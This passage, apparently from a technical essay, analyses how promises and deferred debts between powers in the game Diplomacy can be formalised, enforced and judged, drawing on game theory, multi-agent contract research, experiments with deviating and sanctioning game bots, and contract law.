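One party can sometimes end an obligation alone. Singh distinguishes between release, which the creditor or the group can grant, and cancellation by the debtor, which is subject to the group's rules. Germany can let England off the support, but England needs a clause that permits it to withdraw. The clause could require England to do something else in return, such as support Germany into a different centre. Chopra and Singh's language can also express compensation after a violation. In one example, a merchant who fails to deliver must refund 110% of the payment. In Diplomacy, the compensation would have to be another promise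 of orders, which the same player might also break.

Russia could join the deal by signing it, and the contract would then contain a third restriction:

```
D = (R_ENG, R_GER, R_RUS)
```

Russia might promise Germany to leave Sweden in Fall 1902 in return for English support elsewhere in 1903. The program would need to record each obligation separately, including who owes it and to whom, because Russia could leave Sweden on time while England failed to support Russia. With three powers, the breach state would also have to distinguish seven combinations of defectors, compared with three in a two-power deal (either power or both).

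England and Germany cannot impose such terms on Russia by themselves. *Lending Petri nets and contracts (2012)* gives the example of an attacker whose contract requires someone else to hand over an airplane. To prevent this, the paper's method does not allow certain contracts to be combined. A Diplomacy program could more simply accept a restriction on a power only if that power has signed it.

Players can also transfer debts. Singh calls it delegation when a new debtor takes over and assignment when a new creditor does. Russia might take over England's debt by promising to leave Sweden to Germany, or Germany might assign its claim to France, so that England owed France a support instead. Under Singh's definition, the new debtor or the group can delegate a debt without the creditor's consent. Diplomacy players would be wise to require that consent. Otherwise England could pass its debt to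 a power that was about to be eliminated, and Germany would have little chance of collecting it.

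## Whether the player who is paid first will pay back

A contract can record that England owes Germany a support in Fall 1902, but England still writes its own orders. By then England has owned Belgium for a year and built two units, and Germany cannot take back the support it gave. Unless a program forces England to keep the contract, England has a reason to return the support only if doing so leaves it at least as well off as breaking its promise.

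### The condition for repaying

England has to compare three quantities, all of them changes in its chance of winning:

```
England repays if   G ≤ F + H
```

G is what England gains immediately by breaking the promise. F is the value of the future cooperation it would lose, and H is the harm it would suffer if Germany punished it.

In the earlier invented example, repaying lowers England's chance of winning from 20% to 19%, so G is one percentage point. Suppose further deals with Germany would add three points to England's chance, and England has a 40% chance of getting them if it keeps its word. If Germany refuses all further deals after a breach, F is 40% of three points, or 1.2 points, and England should repay even if Germany doesn't retaliate in any other way. If the chance of further deals is 25%, F falls to 0.75 points, and England should repay only if it expects a breach to bring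 at least 0.25 points of other harm from Germany.

G also depends on England's best alternative use of its fleet. If Russia leaves St Petersburg empty in Fall 1902, the fleet in Norway could move there rather than support Germany, and G might be four points instead of one.

In Fall 1901, Germany has to estimate how likely England is to repay before deciding whether to help, but helping also changes that likelihood. With Belgium and two more units, England needs Germany less and has less to fear from it, so F and H may both shrink before the debt is due. Germany could raise F by making the deal public, since France and Italy might also stop trusting England if it broke its word, but this would also warn Russia about the attack on Sweden.

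### No later installment protects the last one

England's support in Fall 1902 is the last obligation under the deal. England gains nothing more from the contract by giving it, so any reason to repay has to come from outside the contract.

Adding another installment only moves the problem to the new last installment. Suppose Germany also promises to help England into St Petersburg in Fall 1903. That gives England a reason to repay in 1902, but Germany's help now comes last, so Germany has no reason to give it. If England foresees this, it does not repay in 1902, and if Germany foresees that, it does not help in 1901. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and it works for any number of installments if everybody knows which one is the last.

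Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, looked for ways in which two programs could trade without a law to hold them to their contract. The idea is to split the exchange so that, at every step, both sides gain more by continuing than by disappearing with what they have. Despotovic and Aberer, in *Trust-Aware Delivery of Composite Goods*, give the conditions for a seller who delivers several items to a buyer who pays in parts:

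```
least the buyer must have paid = price − worth to the buyer of the items still to come
most the buyer may have paid   = price − cost to the seller of the items still to come
```

A buyer who has paid less than the first amount still owes more than the remaining items are worth, so the buyer is better off leaving the deal. If the buyer has paid more than the second amount, the remaining payments will not cover the seller's costs, so the seller is better off leaving.

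Suppose two items cost the seller 2 each, are worth 4 each to the buyer, and sell for 6 together. The buyer can safely pay 2 before the first delivery. But the buyer must have paid at most 4 before the second delivery and at least 6 after it. No payment satisfies both conditions, so either the buyer gets both items and still owes 2, or the seller has already received too much to have a reason to deliver the second item.

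The same thing happens at the end of any isolated exchange in which the last item costs the seller something. Despotovic and Aberer discuss one solution, in which parties lose something by defecting, such as their reputation in later trades. If the buyer would lose 2 in this way, the buyer has no reason to withhold the last payment. England's debt is also safe if England would lose at least one point outside the deal by defaulting.

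### Splitting the debt

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling imagines two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives second is tempted to keep the money, so neither wants to give first. If they divide the gifts into many small ones and take turns, neither risks more than one small gift at a time.

Splitting a debt into installments reduces the temptation to default at the end, but doesn't remove it. Suppose England owes Germany help with three centres, and would lose 1.2 points' worth of cooperation by breaking its promise. If it had to give all the help in one year, it would give up three points, so it would break the promise. If England instead helps with one centre a year, giving up one point each time, and Germany returns a favour in between, England has reason to give even the last installment, because one point is less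 than the 1.2 it would lose by defaulting.

Schelling also recommends small bargains as practice for large ones, because they show each side that the other understands the value of trust. England and Germany could start in Spring 1901 by agreeing to keep out of a single province for one turn.

Diplomacy limits how finely players can divide a deal, because a centre belongs to one power or to nobody, and a fleet cannot give half a support. England's promise to wait in Norway during Spring 1902 can be written as a separate installment, but the waiting is worth nothing to Germany without the support that follows. Despotovic and Aberer's method needs goods that divide into parts whose values add up, which is roughly true of a deal over three centres but not of a deal over Sweden alone.

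When a job can't be divided, Schelling suggests compensating the person who does it with something else. Two neighbours might each value a scout troop at eight hours a week, while running it takes one person ten. Both can gain if one runs the troop and the other pays them cash or does five hours of gardening for them. England and Germany already do something similar when they exchange help in Belgium for help in Sweden, but each side's contribution is still large and indivisible.

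### Taking turns

England and Germany could also agree to go on helping each other with no fixed end. Suppose each favour costs the giver c and is worth b to the receiver, and there is a probability δ after each one that the series will continue. A power that pays its debt and keeps to the pattern can expect:

```
−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − …  =  (δb − c)(1 + δ² + δ⁴ + …)
```

If it stops, it gets nothing more, so paying makes sense when:

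```
c ≤ δb
```

If a favour takes one point from the giver and gives the receiver four, the series needs at least a 25% chance of continuing for returning a favour to be worthwhile. Backward induction no longer applies, because the players do not know which favour will be the last.

But players can often see the end of a Diplomacy game coming. A power with 16 centres may be one year from winning, and it then has little use for a favour the year after. Only one player can win outright, so each centre Germany helps England take also brings England closer to a victory Germany does not share. As the game goes on, c tends to rise and δ tends to fall.

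### Swaps, hostages and referees

A swap in a single turn leaves no debt behind, but it does not remove the temptation to cheat. If each support costs one point to give and brings the other side four, the players face these outcomes:

| | Germany gives support | Germany withholds support |
|---|---|---|
| England gives support | Both gain 3 | England loses 1, Germany gains 4 |
| England withholds support | England gains 4, Germany loses 1 | Neither gains anything |

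Each player is one point better off withholding its support, whatever the other does. Schelling points out that if the players move in turn, the exchange can work as long as the player who moves second can make a binding promise. If they move at the same time, both must be able to make one. A swap therefore needs two binding promises instead of one, but Germany doesn't have to predict England's position a year ahead, and Russia has no time to interfere.

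A hostage can help with a deferred debt. Suppose England moves its fleet out of Belgium after Fall 1901 and leaves the centre empty, next to Germany's army in Ruhr. If England breaks its promise in Fall 1902, Germany can enter Belgium the following Spring and own it after the Fall. If England would be four points worse off without Belgium, and Germany has a 50% chance of taking it, England's expected loss, H, is two points, which is more than the one point it gains by breaking its promise.

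Belgium is an awkward hostage, though, because France can also reach it, and Germany might seize it even if England has done nothing wrong. The deal's truce covers only Spring 1902, so Germany could enter Belgium in the same Fall turn that England supports Germany into Sweden.

The deal also exposes Denmark, a German centre, because Germany's fleet leaves it empty when it moves to Sweden. If England has sent one of its new fleets to the North Sea, that fleet can take Denmark in the same turn. England would have given the promised support and broken none of the terms, but Germany would have gained one centre and lost another. The players should extend the truce to cover Fall 1902.

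The players could also make betrayal less profitable. Schelling gives the example of firms that agree to stay out of each other's markets and redesign their products so that the products would not sell there. England could similarly promise to build armies rather than fleets in Winter 1901, since an army in London cannot reach Denmark without a convoy.

The players could also bring in a third party. Sandholm and Wang, in *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design*, compare exchanges with no third party, with a trusted one, and with one that steps in only if something goes wrong. In Diplomacy, the program that runs the game could act as the third party by rejecting orders that break a contract. The tactical module in BANDANA's league had much the same effect, but under the ordinary rules England can order whatever it likes.

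### Agents that break contracts and agents that punish them

Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind tested how agents behave when they can break their promises and others can respond. They kept the one-turn contracts and both negotiation protocols from their earlier tests but made the contracts non-binding. They compared six kinds of agent.

| Agent | How it treats its own contracts | How it treats an agent that breaks a contract with it |
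|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps them | Carries on as before |
| Simple Deviator | Forgets them when choosing its orders | Carries on as before |
| Conditional Deviator | Breaks them whenever it expects to gain | Carries on as before |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps them | Makes no more contracts with it |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps them | Tries to reduce its chance of winning |
| Learned Deviator | Keeps them until a good moment, then acts like a Conditional Deviator | Carries on as before |

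The Conditional Deviator finds its best orders overall, assuming its partners will keep their side of the contract. It then finds the best orders its contracts allow. If the first set gives it a better chance of winning, it breaks the contract.

In games with one to six deviators and Baseline Negotiators in the remaining places, even Simple Deviators did clearly better than the honest agents, and Conditional Deviators won two or three times as often. The condition for repaying predicts this. Baseline Negotiators will sign a new contract with a cheat on the next turn, so F and H are both zero and any gain is a reason to cheat.

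Binary Negotiators make F positive by refusing to deal with the cheat for the rest of the game. Sanctioning Agents also make H positive. After power j breaks a contract with power i, the Sanctioning Agent playing i chooses the orders that maximise:

```
V_i − αV_j
```

V_i and V_j are the agent's and the cheat's chances of winning, and α sets how much weight the agent gives to reducing the cheat's chances. Kramár and colleagues used α = 1. Suppose England has cheated Germany, and Germany can choose between orders that leave it at 16% and England at 20%, and orders that leave it at 15% and England at 17%. An ordinary agent would choose the first. A Sanctioning Agent scores them at −4 and −2 and chooses the second, which lowers its own chance by one point and England's by three.

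Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and did better than them in some games. Sanctioning Agents were a stronger defence. When they outnumbered the deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent.

### A deviator that waits

Conditional Deviators cheat for even a slight advantage, so they provoke retaliation early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed the Learned Deviator to choose its moment. It looks at two numbers:

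```
φ = V_i(best orders overall) − V_i(best orders that keep every contract)
ψ = min(V_j, 1 − V_i − V_j)
```

The first number, φ, is the immediate gain from cheating, like G in the condition for repaying. The second, ψ, is a rough measure of how much retaliation could hurt the agent. It uses the chances that would follow a breach, and j is the agent's strongest contract partner. The agent keeps its contracts until φ is above one threshold and ψ is below another.

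In the running deal, England would gain one point by cheating in Fall 1902. If that left England at 20% and Germany at 14%, ψ would be 14%, the smaller of 14% and 66%. If England were at 60% later in the game, ψ would be only 5% whether Germany was at 5% or 35%. At 35%, Germany would be strong, but as England's only serious rival it would be trying to stop England anyway, so England would have less to lose by provoking it.

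Kramár and colleagues tested various pairs of thresholds, each in more than 40,000 games with one Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents. The best settings gave these results:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn on which it broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of the games in which it did so | 101 turns | 110 turns |
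| Share of those games that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |

The Learned Deviator won more than half of the games in which it cheated, but it usually cheated when it was already in a strong position, so cheating does not fully explain those wins. Across all games, its advantage was tiny. Because of the threat of retaliation, an agent whose only goal was winning kept almost all its contracts.

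The arrangement is not quite stable, because retaliation also hurts the agent that retaliates. If many agents cheat, a Sanctioning Agent may do better by leaving some breaches unpunished, and it might also start to cheat. Kramár and colleagues describe a population of Sanctioning Agents as only near an equilibrium.

A player who can choose whether to retaliate also has to make the threat believable. England may doubt that Germany would spend the rest of the game fighting it over one missing support. Schelling advises dividing large threats into small ones. For example, a government that gives foreign aid can make a small cut for each small misuse of funds instead of threatening to end the aid altogether. Germany could likewise withhold one support for each one it fails to receive. DeepMind's agents didn't have this credibility problem because their programmers had already decided how they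 would respond.

### From one-turn contracts to a deferred debt

These results apply only in part to the support England owes. Under a one-turn contract, each side benefits in the same turn as it does its part, and the agents look for contracts that improve both sides' chances. England gains nothing by giving its support in Fall 1902, because it received its benefit a year before. It is therefore likely to be tempted to break the deal whenever it owes support, while for a partner in a one-turn contract, keeping the contract may often be the best move anyway.

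Germany's help also makes England stronger, and so harder to punish, before England has to repay. No agent in the experiments had to do its part a year before its partner, so the experiments do not show how often agents would default after being helped in this way. The agents also had only one turn's orders to check. In a deal that lasts several turns, an agent that retaliates automatically may punish the wrong player.

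The value of future contracts still gives a power reason to repay. A power that cheated a Binary Negotiator could make no new contracts with it for the rest of the game. If England and Germany also make useful one-turn deals, England risks losing them all by refusing to repay, so the debt is safer than it would be between two powers that seldom cooperate. Judging by when the Learned Deviator broke its contracts, Germany should be most careful with debts that fall due when England is close to winning or when Germany is too weak to retaliate.

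Language models do not necessarily follow these incentives. In Wyse and colleagues' CT-Bench, one model broke almost none of its promises and another broke nearly all of its own, although both played the same game. A creditor therefore needs to know about the particular debtor as well as its incentives.

### Keeping track of who repays

An early program called Diplomat tried to work out whether other players would pay it back by estimating their loyalty and willingness to take risks from their actions and messages (Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann, *Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations*, 1989). It also kept a record of its agreements and assumed that an agreed detail still held until the other player contradicted it in words or actions. Diplomat had adjustable personality traits of its own, including loyalty, and it sometimes broke agreements too.

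Kraus and colleagues examined 63 agreements that Diplomat had signed and found that in 92% of them it correctly predicted whether its ally intended to keep the agreement. This figure is hard to judge because they do not say how many of the allies intended to keep their word. If nine in ten did, a program that trusted everybody would have been right almost as often.

DipBlue, a later bot, represents its relationship with each player as a single number, a trust ratio that starts at 1 (Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis, 2015, *DipBlue*). The ratio falls after attacks and betrayals, and rises when a player keeps an agreement or leaves a neighbour alone. A betrayal by a trusted ally lowers it more than the same act by an enemy. DipBlue gives more weight to requests from players it trusts. It also reconsiders its own promises when the time comes to carry them out, and may not keep its side of a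 deal if trust has fallen since it made the deal.

Its negotiation language had no dates, so it could not have written down what England owed. It could still have trusted England less if England attacked before doing its part, or more if England kept its other agreements. Diplominator's credit accounts would have suited this purpose better.

Ferreira and colleagues tested DipBlue in sets of 70 games. Its average position was best when it played alongside a negotiating bot that could not detect betrayals, and worse when its partner was another DipBlue, which could detect and react to them. Against six bots that did not negotiate, DipBlue did worse than a simpler version without trust or negotiation, finishing in position 4.63 on average compared with 4.3. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that DipBlue became too aggressive towards neighbours that attacked it.

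An estimate of trust is most useful when it also limits how much a player risks. Despotovic and Aberer derive such a limit for sellers, and it works for Germany too:

```
exposure ≤ (full gain − smallest acceptable gain) / (1 − p)
```

Here p is the probability that England will repay. Germany has an 18% chance if England repays and a 14% chance if England does not, so its exposure is four points. The full gain is three points, from 15% to 18%. Suppose Germany wants to gain at least one point on average. If p is 60%, the limit on exposure is five points, and Germany can accept the deal. If p is 40%, the limit is about 3.3 points, and Germany should refuse or ask for better terms.

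Germany should not use England's past record alone as p. The Learned Deviator kept more than 99% of its contracts but broke the few that mattered most. If England has kept ten small promises, Germany can reasonably trust it with an eleventh small one, but those ten are much weaker evidence of what England will do when withholding a single support could win it the game.

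## Who defected first when a later installment fails

Suppose Russia still holds Sweden after Fall 1902 and England never ordered the promised support. Germany helped England into Belgium and got nothing back, so it will say that England broke the deal. Germany may be right, but England may have had an excuse, or Germany may have broken the deal first. To find out, a referee needs the contract and the positions and orders from every turn since Fall 1901, all of which are available by then.

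### A procedure for finding the first breach

The referee, human or program, can go through the deal one turn at a time:

```
breaches = empty list
for each turn since the players signed:
    new = empty list
    for each promise due this turn:
        skip it if the debtor's orders match it
        skip it if it was impossible and the debtor did not cause that
        skip it if an entry in breaches releases the debtor from it
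        otherwise add (turn, debtor, promise) to new
    add new to breaches
first defection = all entries from the earliest turn in breaches
```

Suppose Germany moves its fleet from Denmark to the Baltic Sea in Spring 1902. Germany had promised to hold, it could have held, and England had broken nothing, so the program records a breach by Germany. In the Fall, England does not give its support. England has an excuse, because it promised to support a fleet in Denmark and Germany has taken that fleet away. Even without the excuse, England would owe nothing, because Germany's breach came first. Germany had also promised to move that fleet from Denmark to Sweden in the Fall. Germany's own Spring move, the first defection, made this impossible, so the program records a second breach by Germany.

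The program checks every promise due in a turn before it adds any of that turn's breaches to the list. Otherwise, if both powers broke promises in the same turn, it would blame only the one it checked first.

Order results can also be evidence. Suppose England orders the support and Germany keeps its fleet in Denmark. The DAIDE server then marks England's support NSO ("no such order"), which shows that England did its part and Germany did not make the matching move. If Germany's fleet has already left Denmark, England has no such proof, because the server normally rejects an order to support a missing unit. Under DAIDE's AOA option, the server accepts impossible orders and publishes them with the rest, so England could order the useless support to show that it was willing.

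A lost connection is harder to classify. If a power doesn't send its orders in time, its units hold, so England's fleet in Norway wouldn't support anybody. DAIDE's server announces that such a power is in "civil disorder", so the referee can tell what happened, but the contract needs a rule on whether a lost connection counts as an excuse.

### Seven disputes under four rules

Simpler rules than this procedure often give different answers. Plain matching only compares each promise with the debtor's orders. BANDANA's validity test, used as a rule for judging, first drops any promise that is impossible in the current position. Under dependent promises, a power owes nothing more to a partner that has already broken the deal. If the players promised results instead of orders, only ownership matters. Germany is then in breach if England doesn't own Belgium after Fall 1901, and England is in breach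 if Germany doesn't own Sweden after Fall 1902.

The table applies each rule to seven versions of the running deal. Russia's fleet stays in Sweden throughout, and each power keeps any promise the description doesn't mention. Each cell lists every breach under that rule, so the first defection is the earliest breach listed.

| What happens | Plain matching | Validity test | Dependent promises | Promised results |
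|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Fall 1902, England sends its fleet to Sweden instead of supporting Germany | England | England | England | England |
| England orders the support, but a Russian army attacks Norway from St Petersburg and cuts it | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | England |
| In Spring 1902, England's fleet leaves Norway for the Norwegian Sea, so it cannot give support in the Fall | England in Spring and Fall | England in Spring | England in Spring and Fall | England in Fall |
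| In Spring 1902, Germany's fleet tries to enter the North Sea and bounces off an English fleet coming from Edinburgh; England withholds its support in the Fall | Germany in Spring, England in Fall | Germany in Spring, England in Fall | Germany in Spring | England in Fall |
| In Spring 1902, England's fleet leaves Norway and Germany's leaves Denmark | Both in Spring and Fall | Both in Spring | Both in Spring | England in Fall |
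| Germany gives its support in 1901, but France bounces England out of Belgium; England withholds its support in 1902 | England | England | England | Germany in 1901, England in 1902 |
| France falsely warns England that Germany is about to attack; in Fall 1902, England withholds its support and attacks Denmark | England | England | England | England |

The full procedure and dependent promises give the same answer in all seven cases. They would differ if Russia drove England's fleet out of Norway. Only the full procedure would then excuse England, because dependent promises excuse England only if Germany has broken a promise, and it has not.

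The bounce in the North Sea shows why linking the promises matters. Germany's fleet remains in Denmark after Spring, so England could still give the support in Fall. Plain matching finds two breaches, and a player who looks only at the latest turn will see only England's. If the players promised results, Germany's attack isn't a breach, because it didn't change who owned Belgium or Sweden.

Whether the failed move into Belgium counts as a defection by Germany depends only on what Germany promised. If the contract promised only an order, England received what it was promised and must still do its part in return, even though it may feel that it received nothing.

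The cut support raises the same question from Germany's side, and England could arrange the cut by ordering the support and privately asking Russia to attack Norway from St Petersburg in the same turn. In the public record, England would appear to have kept its promise and been unlucky. England would be responsible only if it had promised that the support would succeed, and then it would be responsible even if it had nothing to do with the attack.

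England's mistaken attack is a breach under every rule, since none of them depends on what England believed. Germany's orders for the same turn show its fleet moving to Sweden as promised, so everybody can see that the warning was false. If England had attacked a turn earlier, Germany would probably have changed its plans for the Fall, and nobody could have learned what it had originally planned. A referee that accepted fear as an excuse would often have no evidence to check it against.

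### Making one's own promise impossible

In the running deal, England promised to hold in Norway in Spring 1902. If it moves its fleet away that season, the validity test drops the Fall promise, but England has still broken the Spring one.

The trick works if the deal leaves out the promise to hold and consists only of Germany's support in 1901 and England's in 1902. England can then sail to the Norwegian Sea in Spring without breaking any promise. In Fall there is no English fleet in Norway, so the promise of support fails the validity test and England no longer owes it. England could even move the fleet to the Skagerrak, which is still next to Sweden, and avoid giving the support, because the promise names a fleet in Norway.

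An agent needs the validity test only to identify which promises it can still carry out, but a referee also needs to know why the others have become impossible.

Gössler and Aştefănoaei (2014) study a similar problem in real-time systems made of several components. When such a system fails, they ask what the outcome would have been if a given component had behaved correctly. This separates the faults that contributed to the failure from those that made no difference. The method suits Diplomacy because a program can change one player's orders in an old turn and resolve the turn again. Players write their orders in secret, so the other players' orders for that turn would have been the same.

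To test England's excuse, the program replays Spring 1902 with the fleet in Norway ordered to hold and every other order unchanged. If the fleet stays in Norway, England made its own promise impossible and the excuse fails. If Russia attacked Norway with support that Spring, as in the rulebook's sample game, the fleet would have been dislodged anyway. England still broke its promise to hold, but that breach did not cause the missing support in the Fall.

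The players have to decide how many of England's orders the program may change. Suppose England had another fleet in the Norwegian Sea that could have supported the fleet in Norway and stopped the attack from dislodging it. If the program may change only the order to the fleet in Norway, England is excused. If it may change all of England's orders, England is responsible for failing to protect the unit it needed to deliver the installment. The power owed the installment would prefer the second version, but that version could tie up much of England's navy.

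This test should not decide whether a power broke a promise it could have kept. Suppose England's and Germany's fleets both leave their places in Spring 1902. If the program puts back only one fleet, the joint attack still fails because the other is missing. Each power could then argue that its own breach made no difference, and neither would be found at fault.

The test can still show how much harm a breach did. If England withholds its support in a turn when Russia attacks Norway from St Petersburg, Germany is no worse off, because the attack would have cut the support and Sweden would have stayed Russian. England broke its word, but the breach didn't lose Germany a centre, so Germany has less reason to ask for large compensation.

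### Albert's rules for breaches

According to van Hal's notes in *Coding Press*, the bot Albert treats breaking a peace or a demilitarized zone as an act of war that cancels all other agreements. Failing to give a promised order is also a breach, but the notes list no consequence for it. An alliance requires no particular action, so a power cannot break one by doing nothing.

A power breaks a peace with Albert if it moves, retreats or supports another unit into a province that contains one of Albert's units or supply centres. The same goes for a few provinces that border only Albert's centres, such as Wales when Albert plays England. A demilitarized zone also rules out builds.

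Suppose Albert plays England and has a peace with Germany. Germany's attempt to enter the North Sea in Spring 1902 would not break the peace, because the North Sea is empty at the start of the turn and borders other powers' centres as well as England's. To protect the North Sea, the players would need a demilitarized zone, and van Hal's example of a one-sided zone keeps Germany out of it. With that zone in place, the same German order would cancel everything, including the support that England owes for Belgium.

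That is a heavy penalty for one failed move, because Germany has already done its part of the deal and would lose the whole repayment. England, as the debtor, would gain from finding such a breach and might have a reason to provoke one.

The rule can also help a debtor that breaks the peace. If Albert plays Germany and England attacks it, all their agreements end, including any under which England owes Germany something. Albert will still treat England as an enemy, but England's debt is gone. A referee using this rule would have to record who broke the peace before deleting the other agreements.

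Van Hal defines each breach as something "the other power" does. If two copies of Albert attacked each other in the same turn, each could correctly record the other's breach but would have no rule for recording its own, so both would go to war, each treating only the other as in breach.

### Verdicts with a date and a set of names

A formal model can treat both attackers alike. Hvitved, Klaedtke and Zalinescu (2012), in *A trace-based model for multiparty contracts*, set out such a model for business contracts, and it also appears as a chapter of a dissertation by Hvitved, in *Contract Formalisation and Modular Implementation of Domain-Specific Languages*. Many models only say whether a course of events satisfies the contract. In this one, a contract is a function that takes the complete record of events and returns a verdict:

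```
verdict = no breach   or   (time of the breach, set of parties in breach)
```

If a contract has several clauses that all apply, the earliest breach determines the overall verdict. If several breaches happen at the same moment, the verdict includes everyone responsible. In Hvitved's example, neither side of a barter hands over its goods, so both are in breach.

For the bounce in the North Sea, the verdict is (Spring 1902, {Germany}), meaning that Germany defected first, in Spring 1902. England's failure to give support in the Fall cannot change this verdict, because a verdict depends only on what happened up to the time of the breach. When both fleets leave their places, the verdict is (Spring 1902, {England, Germany}).

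DAIDE leaves open who is to blame if Germany helps in 1901 and England doesn't repay in 1902, which makes both halves of the ORR clause false. In Hvitved's model, when every option in an either/or contract fails, the party that failed last is to blame, because it knew the other options were gone. Germany's half fails in 1901, when Germany helps, and England's fails in 1902, so England is in breach.

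This doesn't work if the options fail together. Suppose England and Germany promise that at least one of them will attack Sweden in Fall 1902, and neither does. Blaming only one of them would be arbitrary, and Hvitved argues that blaming both only hides the problem. The model therefore excludes such contracts unless the same parties would be to blame under every option. Players can avoid the problem by saying which of them must attack.

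In the model, a missed promise is not yet a breach if the contract provides a remedy. In Hvitved's sample contract, a buyer who pays the second half of a printer's price late owes a 10% fine, and breaches the contract only by failing to pay that too. England and Germany could agree that if England doesn't give the promised support in 1902, it must give that support in 1903 and also leave Belgium. England would then be in breach only if it failed to do that as well.

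*Who's to Blame?*, a blog post about the dissertation, compares this approach to a driver who can afford the speeding ticket. The people who write the contract have to make the penalty large enough to matter and, in Diplomacy, make sure the remedy is still worth something a year later.

With this model, a monitoring program can warn of a breach before it happens. While the outcome is still open, the program reports what the verdict would be if nothing more happened. Once no future event could change the verdict, it reports the verdict as final. After Germany's support in 1901, the program could report that England will be in breach in Fall 1902 unless England acts. If England's fleet then sails to the Norwegian Sea, and the program considers only moves that the rules allow, it can declare in Spring that the Fall breach is certain. Germany would then have time to use its own fleet for something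 else.

Hvitved's model has no built-in excuses. If the players want England to be excused when Russia takes Norway, they have to write that into the contract.

### Blame when both powers must act

The attack on Sweden needs an order from each power, so blame for its failure is harder to assign than blame for a missed payment or delivery. In *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame*, Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues (2023) study two parties that act at the same time and sometimes have to cooperate. The paper records each party's attempts separately, because a list of successful joint actions would not show who had tried.

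Let the joint action be the attack on Sweden, which England attempts by ordering the support and Germany by ordering the move. If the contract obliges England to bring about the attack, their rules give the following verdicts:

| England orders the support | Germany orders the move | In breach |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Yes | No | Germany |
| No | Yes | England |
| No | No | England |

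Germany can breach England's obligation, because England cannot meet it without Germany's help. If England doesn't attempt it and Germany doesn't help, only England is to blame. Kharraz and colleagues reason that a party that doesn't attempt its own obligation relieves the other of the duty to cooperate.

That reasoning is less convincing in Diplomacy, where Germany doesn't know what England has ordered until it is too late to respond. Germany may have cheated without expecting England to do the same. The players can fix this by giving Germany an obligation to attack. If neither then orders its part, each has failed its own obligation, and both are to blame under the rules.

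Sometimes a contract fails and nobody is to blame, because its terms contradict each other. For example, England cannot both support a fleet into Sweden and keep a DAIDE demilitarized zone there, since such a zone also forbids support. Under the rules of Kharraz and colleagues, neither party is responsible for a violation that no action could have avoided.

They also keep a score of each party's mistakes, including those it later remedied. The score would complement Hvitved's treatment of remedies. If England failed to give the support in 1902 but gave it in 1903, it would not be in breach, but its score would still show one failure, which Germany might want to know about before making another deal.

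The logic covers only two parties, so it cannot represent Russia. If England orders the support and Germany the move, the joint action counts as successful even if a Russian army cuts the support. That is the right result for a promise of orders, but the logic is not enough to determine whether a promise that Germany would own Sweden was kept.

### Whose turn it is to act

*On the realizability of contracts in dishonest systems* (Bartoletti, Tuosto and Zunino, 2012) uses "culpable" in a different sense, to describe a party that must act next under the contract. If two parties have made compatible contracts, then at every stage either both have finished or a judge can identify at least one culpable party. A culpable party can clear itself in at most two steps by doing what it owes.

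*An event-based model for contracts* (Bartoletti, Cimoli and colleagues, 2013) shows how the duty passes between parties, using the example of three children who want to share toys. Alice will lend her airplane after Bob has lent his bike, and Bob will lend his bike after Carl has lent his car. Carl will go first if the others promise to follow. At the start, only Carl is culpable. Once he lends his car, only Bob is culpable, and once Bob lends his bike, only Alice is.

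In the running deal, Germany is culpable until it gives its support, and after that England is. If Germany never gives its support, England never becomes culpable, which is the result the players would want. But the model has no deadlines, so England would be culpable as soon as Germany gave its support in Fall 1901, even though England's own support isn't due for a year. "Culpable" here means that a player still owes support, and a referee would have to add deadlines before treating that as a breach.

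Simultaneous orders cause another difficulty. Suppose England and Germany agree to swap supports in a single turn, and England promises to support Germany after Germany has supported England. England is not culpable when it writes its orders, because Germany has done nothing yet. Once the orders are revealed and Germany has given its support, England becomes culpable for not giving support that it can no longer give that turn. If each power instead promises to act in return for the other's promise, both are culpable from the start, and both remain so if neither acts.

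A party may also be unable to clear itself. *Choreography Synthesis as Contract Agreement* (2013) notes that a program can get stuck this way because of its own bugs or the unexpected or malicious behaviour of others. Bartoletti, Tuosto and Zunino point out that an attacker can exploit such weaknesses to get a well-meaning program punished.

Germany could do this to England if the deal consisted only of the two supports. It could move its fleet out of Denmark in Spring 1902 without breaking any promise, then wait for England to miss the support. A referee that used plain matching would record a breach by England and none by Germany. The procedure above excuses England because Germany made the promise impossible to keep.

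### How contract law handles the same disputes

Deals in Diplomacy are unenforceable, but judges have long dealt with similar disputes between buyers and sellers. In *Kingston v Preston*, an English case from 1773, a silk merchant agreed to hand over a business to a man who was to give security for the payments first. The man gave no adequate security and sued when the merchant kept the business. Lord Mansfield held that the merchant's promise depended on the security, so the merchant had not broken it. England's promise to repay Germany depends on Germany's earlier support in the same way.

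Under modern law, a small lapse does not necessarily end a contract. In the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, each party's remaining duties depend on the other not having left a material breach uncorrected. Whether a breach is material depends on factors such as how much of the expected benefit the injured party loses, whether the party in breach is likely to correct it, and whether that party acted in good faith.

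This could change who defected first in the North Sea. Germany's attack failed, its fleet was back in Denmark, and England kept Belgium and Norway. If a judge considered Germany's breach minor, England would still have owed its support, and withholding it would have been the first serious breach. Under the procedure above, any earlier breach is enough to excuse the other player unless the contract specifies otherwise. Players who want the legal rule should list which breaches count as serious, because a program cannot easily assess good faith.

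In American law, section 2-612 of the Uniform Commercial Code says that a default on one installment of a sale breaks the whole contract only if it substantially reduces the value of the whole. If England leaves Norway, Germany loses the only repayment it was going to get, so that breach easily meets the test. One missed favour in a series of ten might not.

Under the same section, a buyer who accepts a defective installment without promptly cancelling, or who demands later installments, brings the contract back into force. By analogy, if England wants to use Germany's Spring attack as a reason to withhold its support, it should tell Germany before the Fall orders, rather than bring up the North Sea only after Germany has planned around that support.

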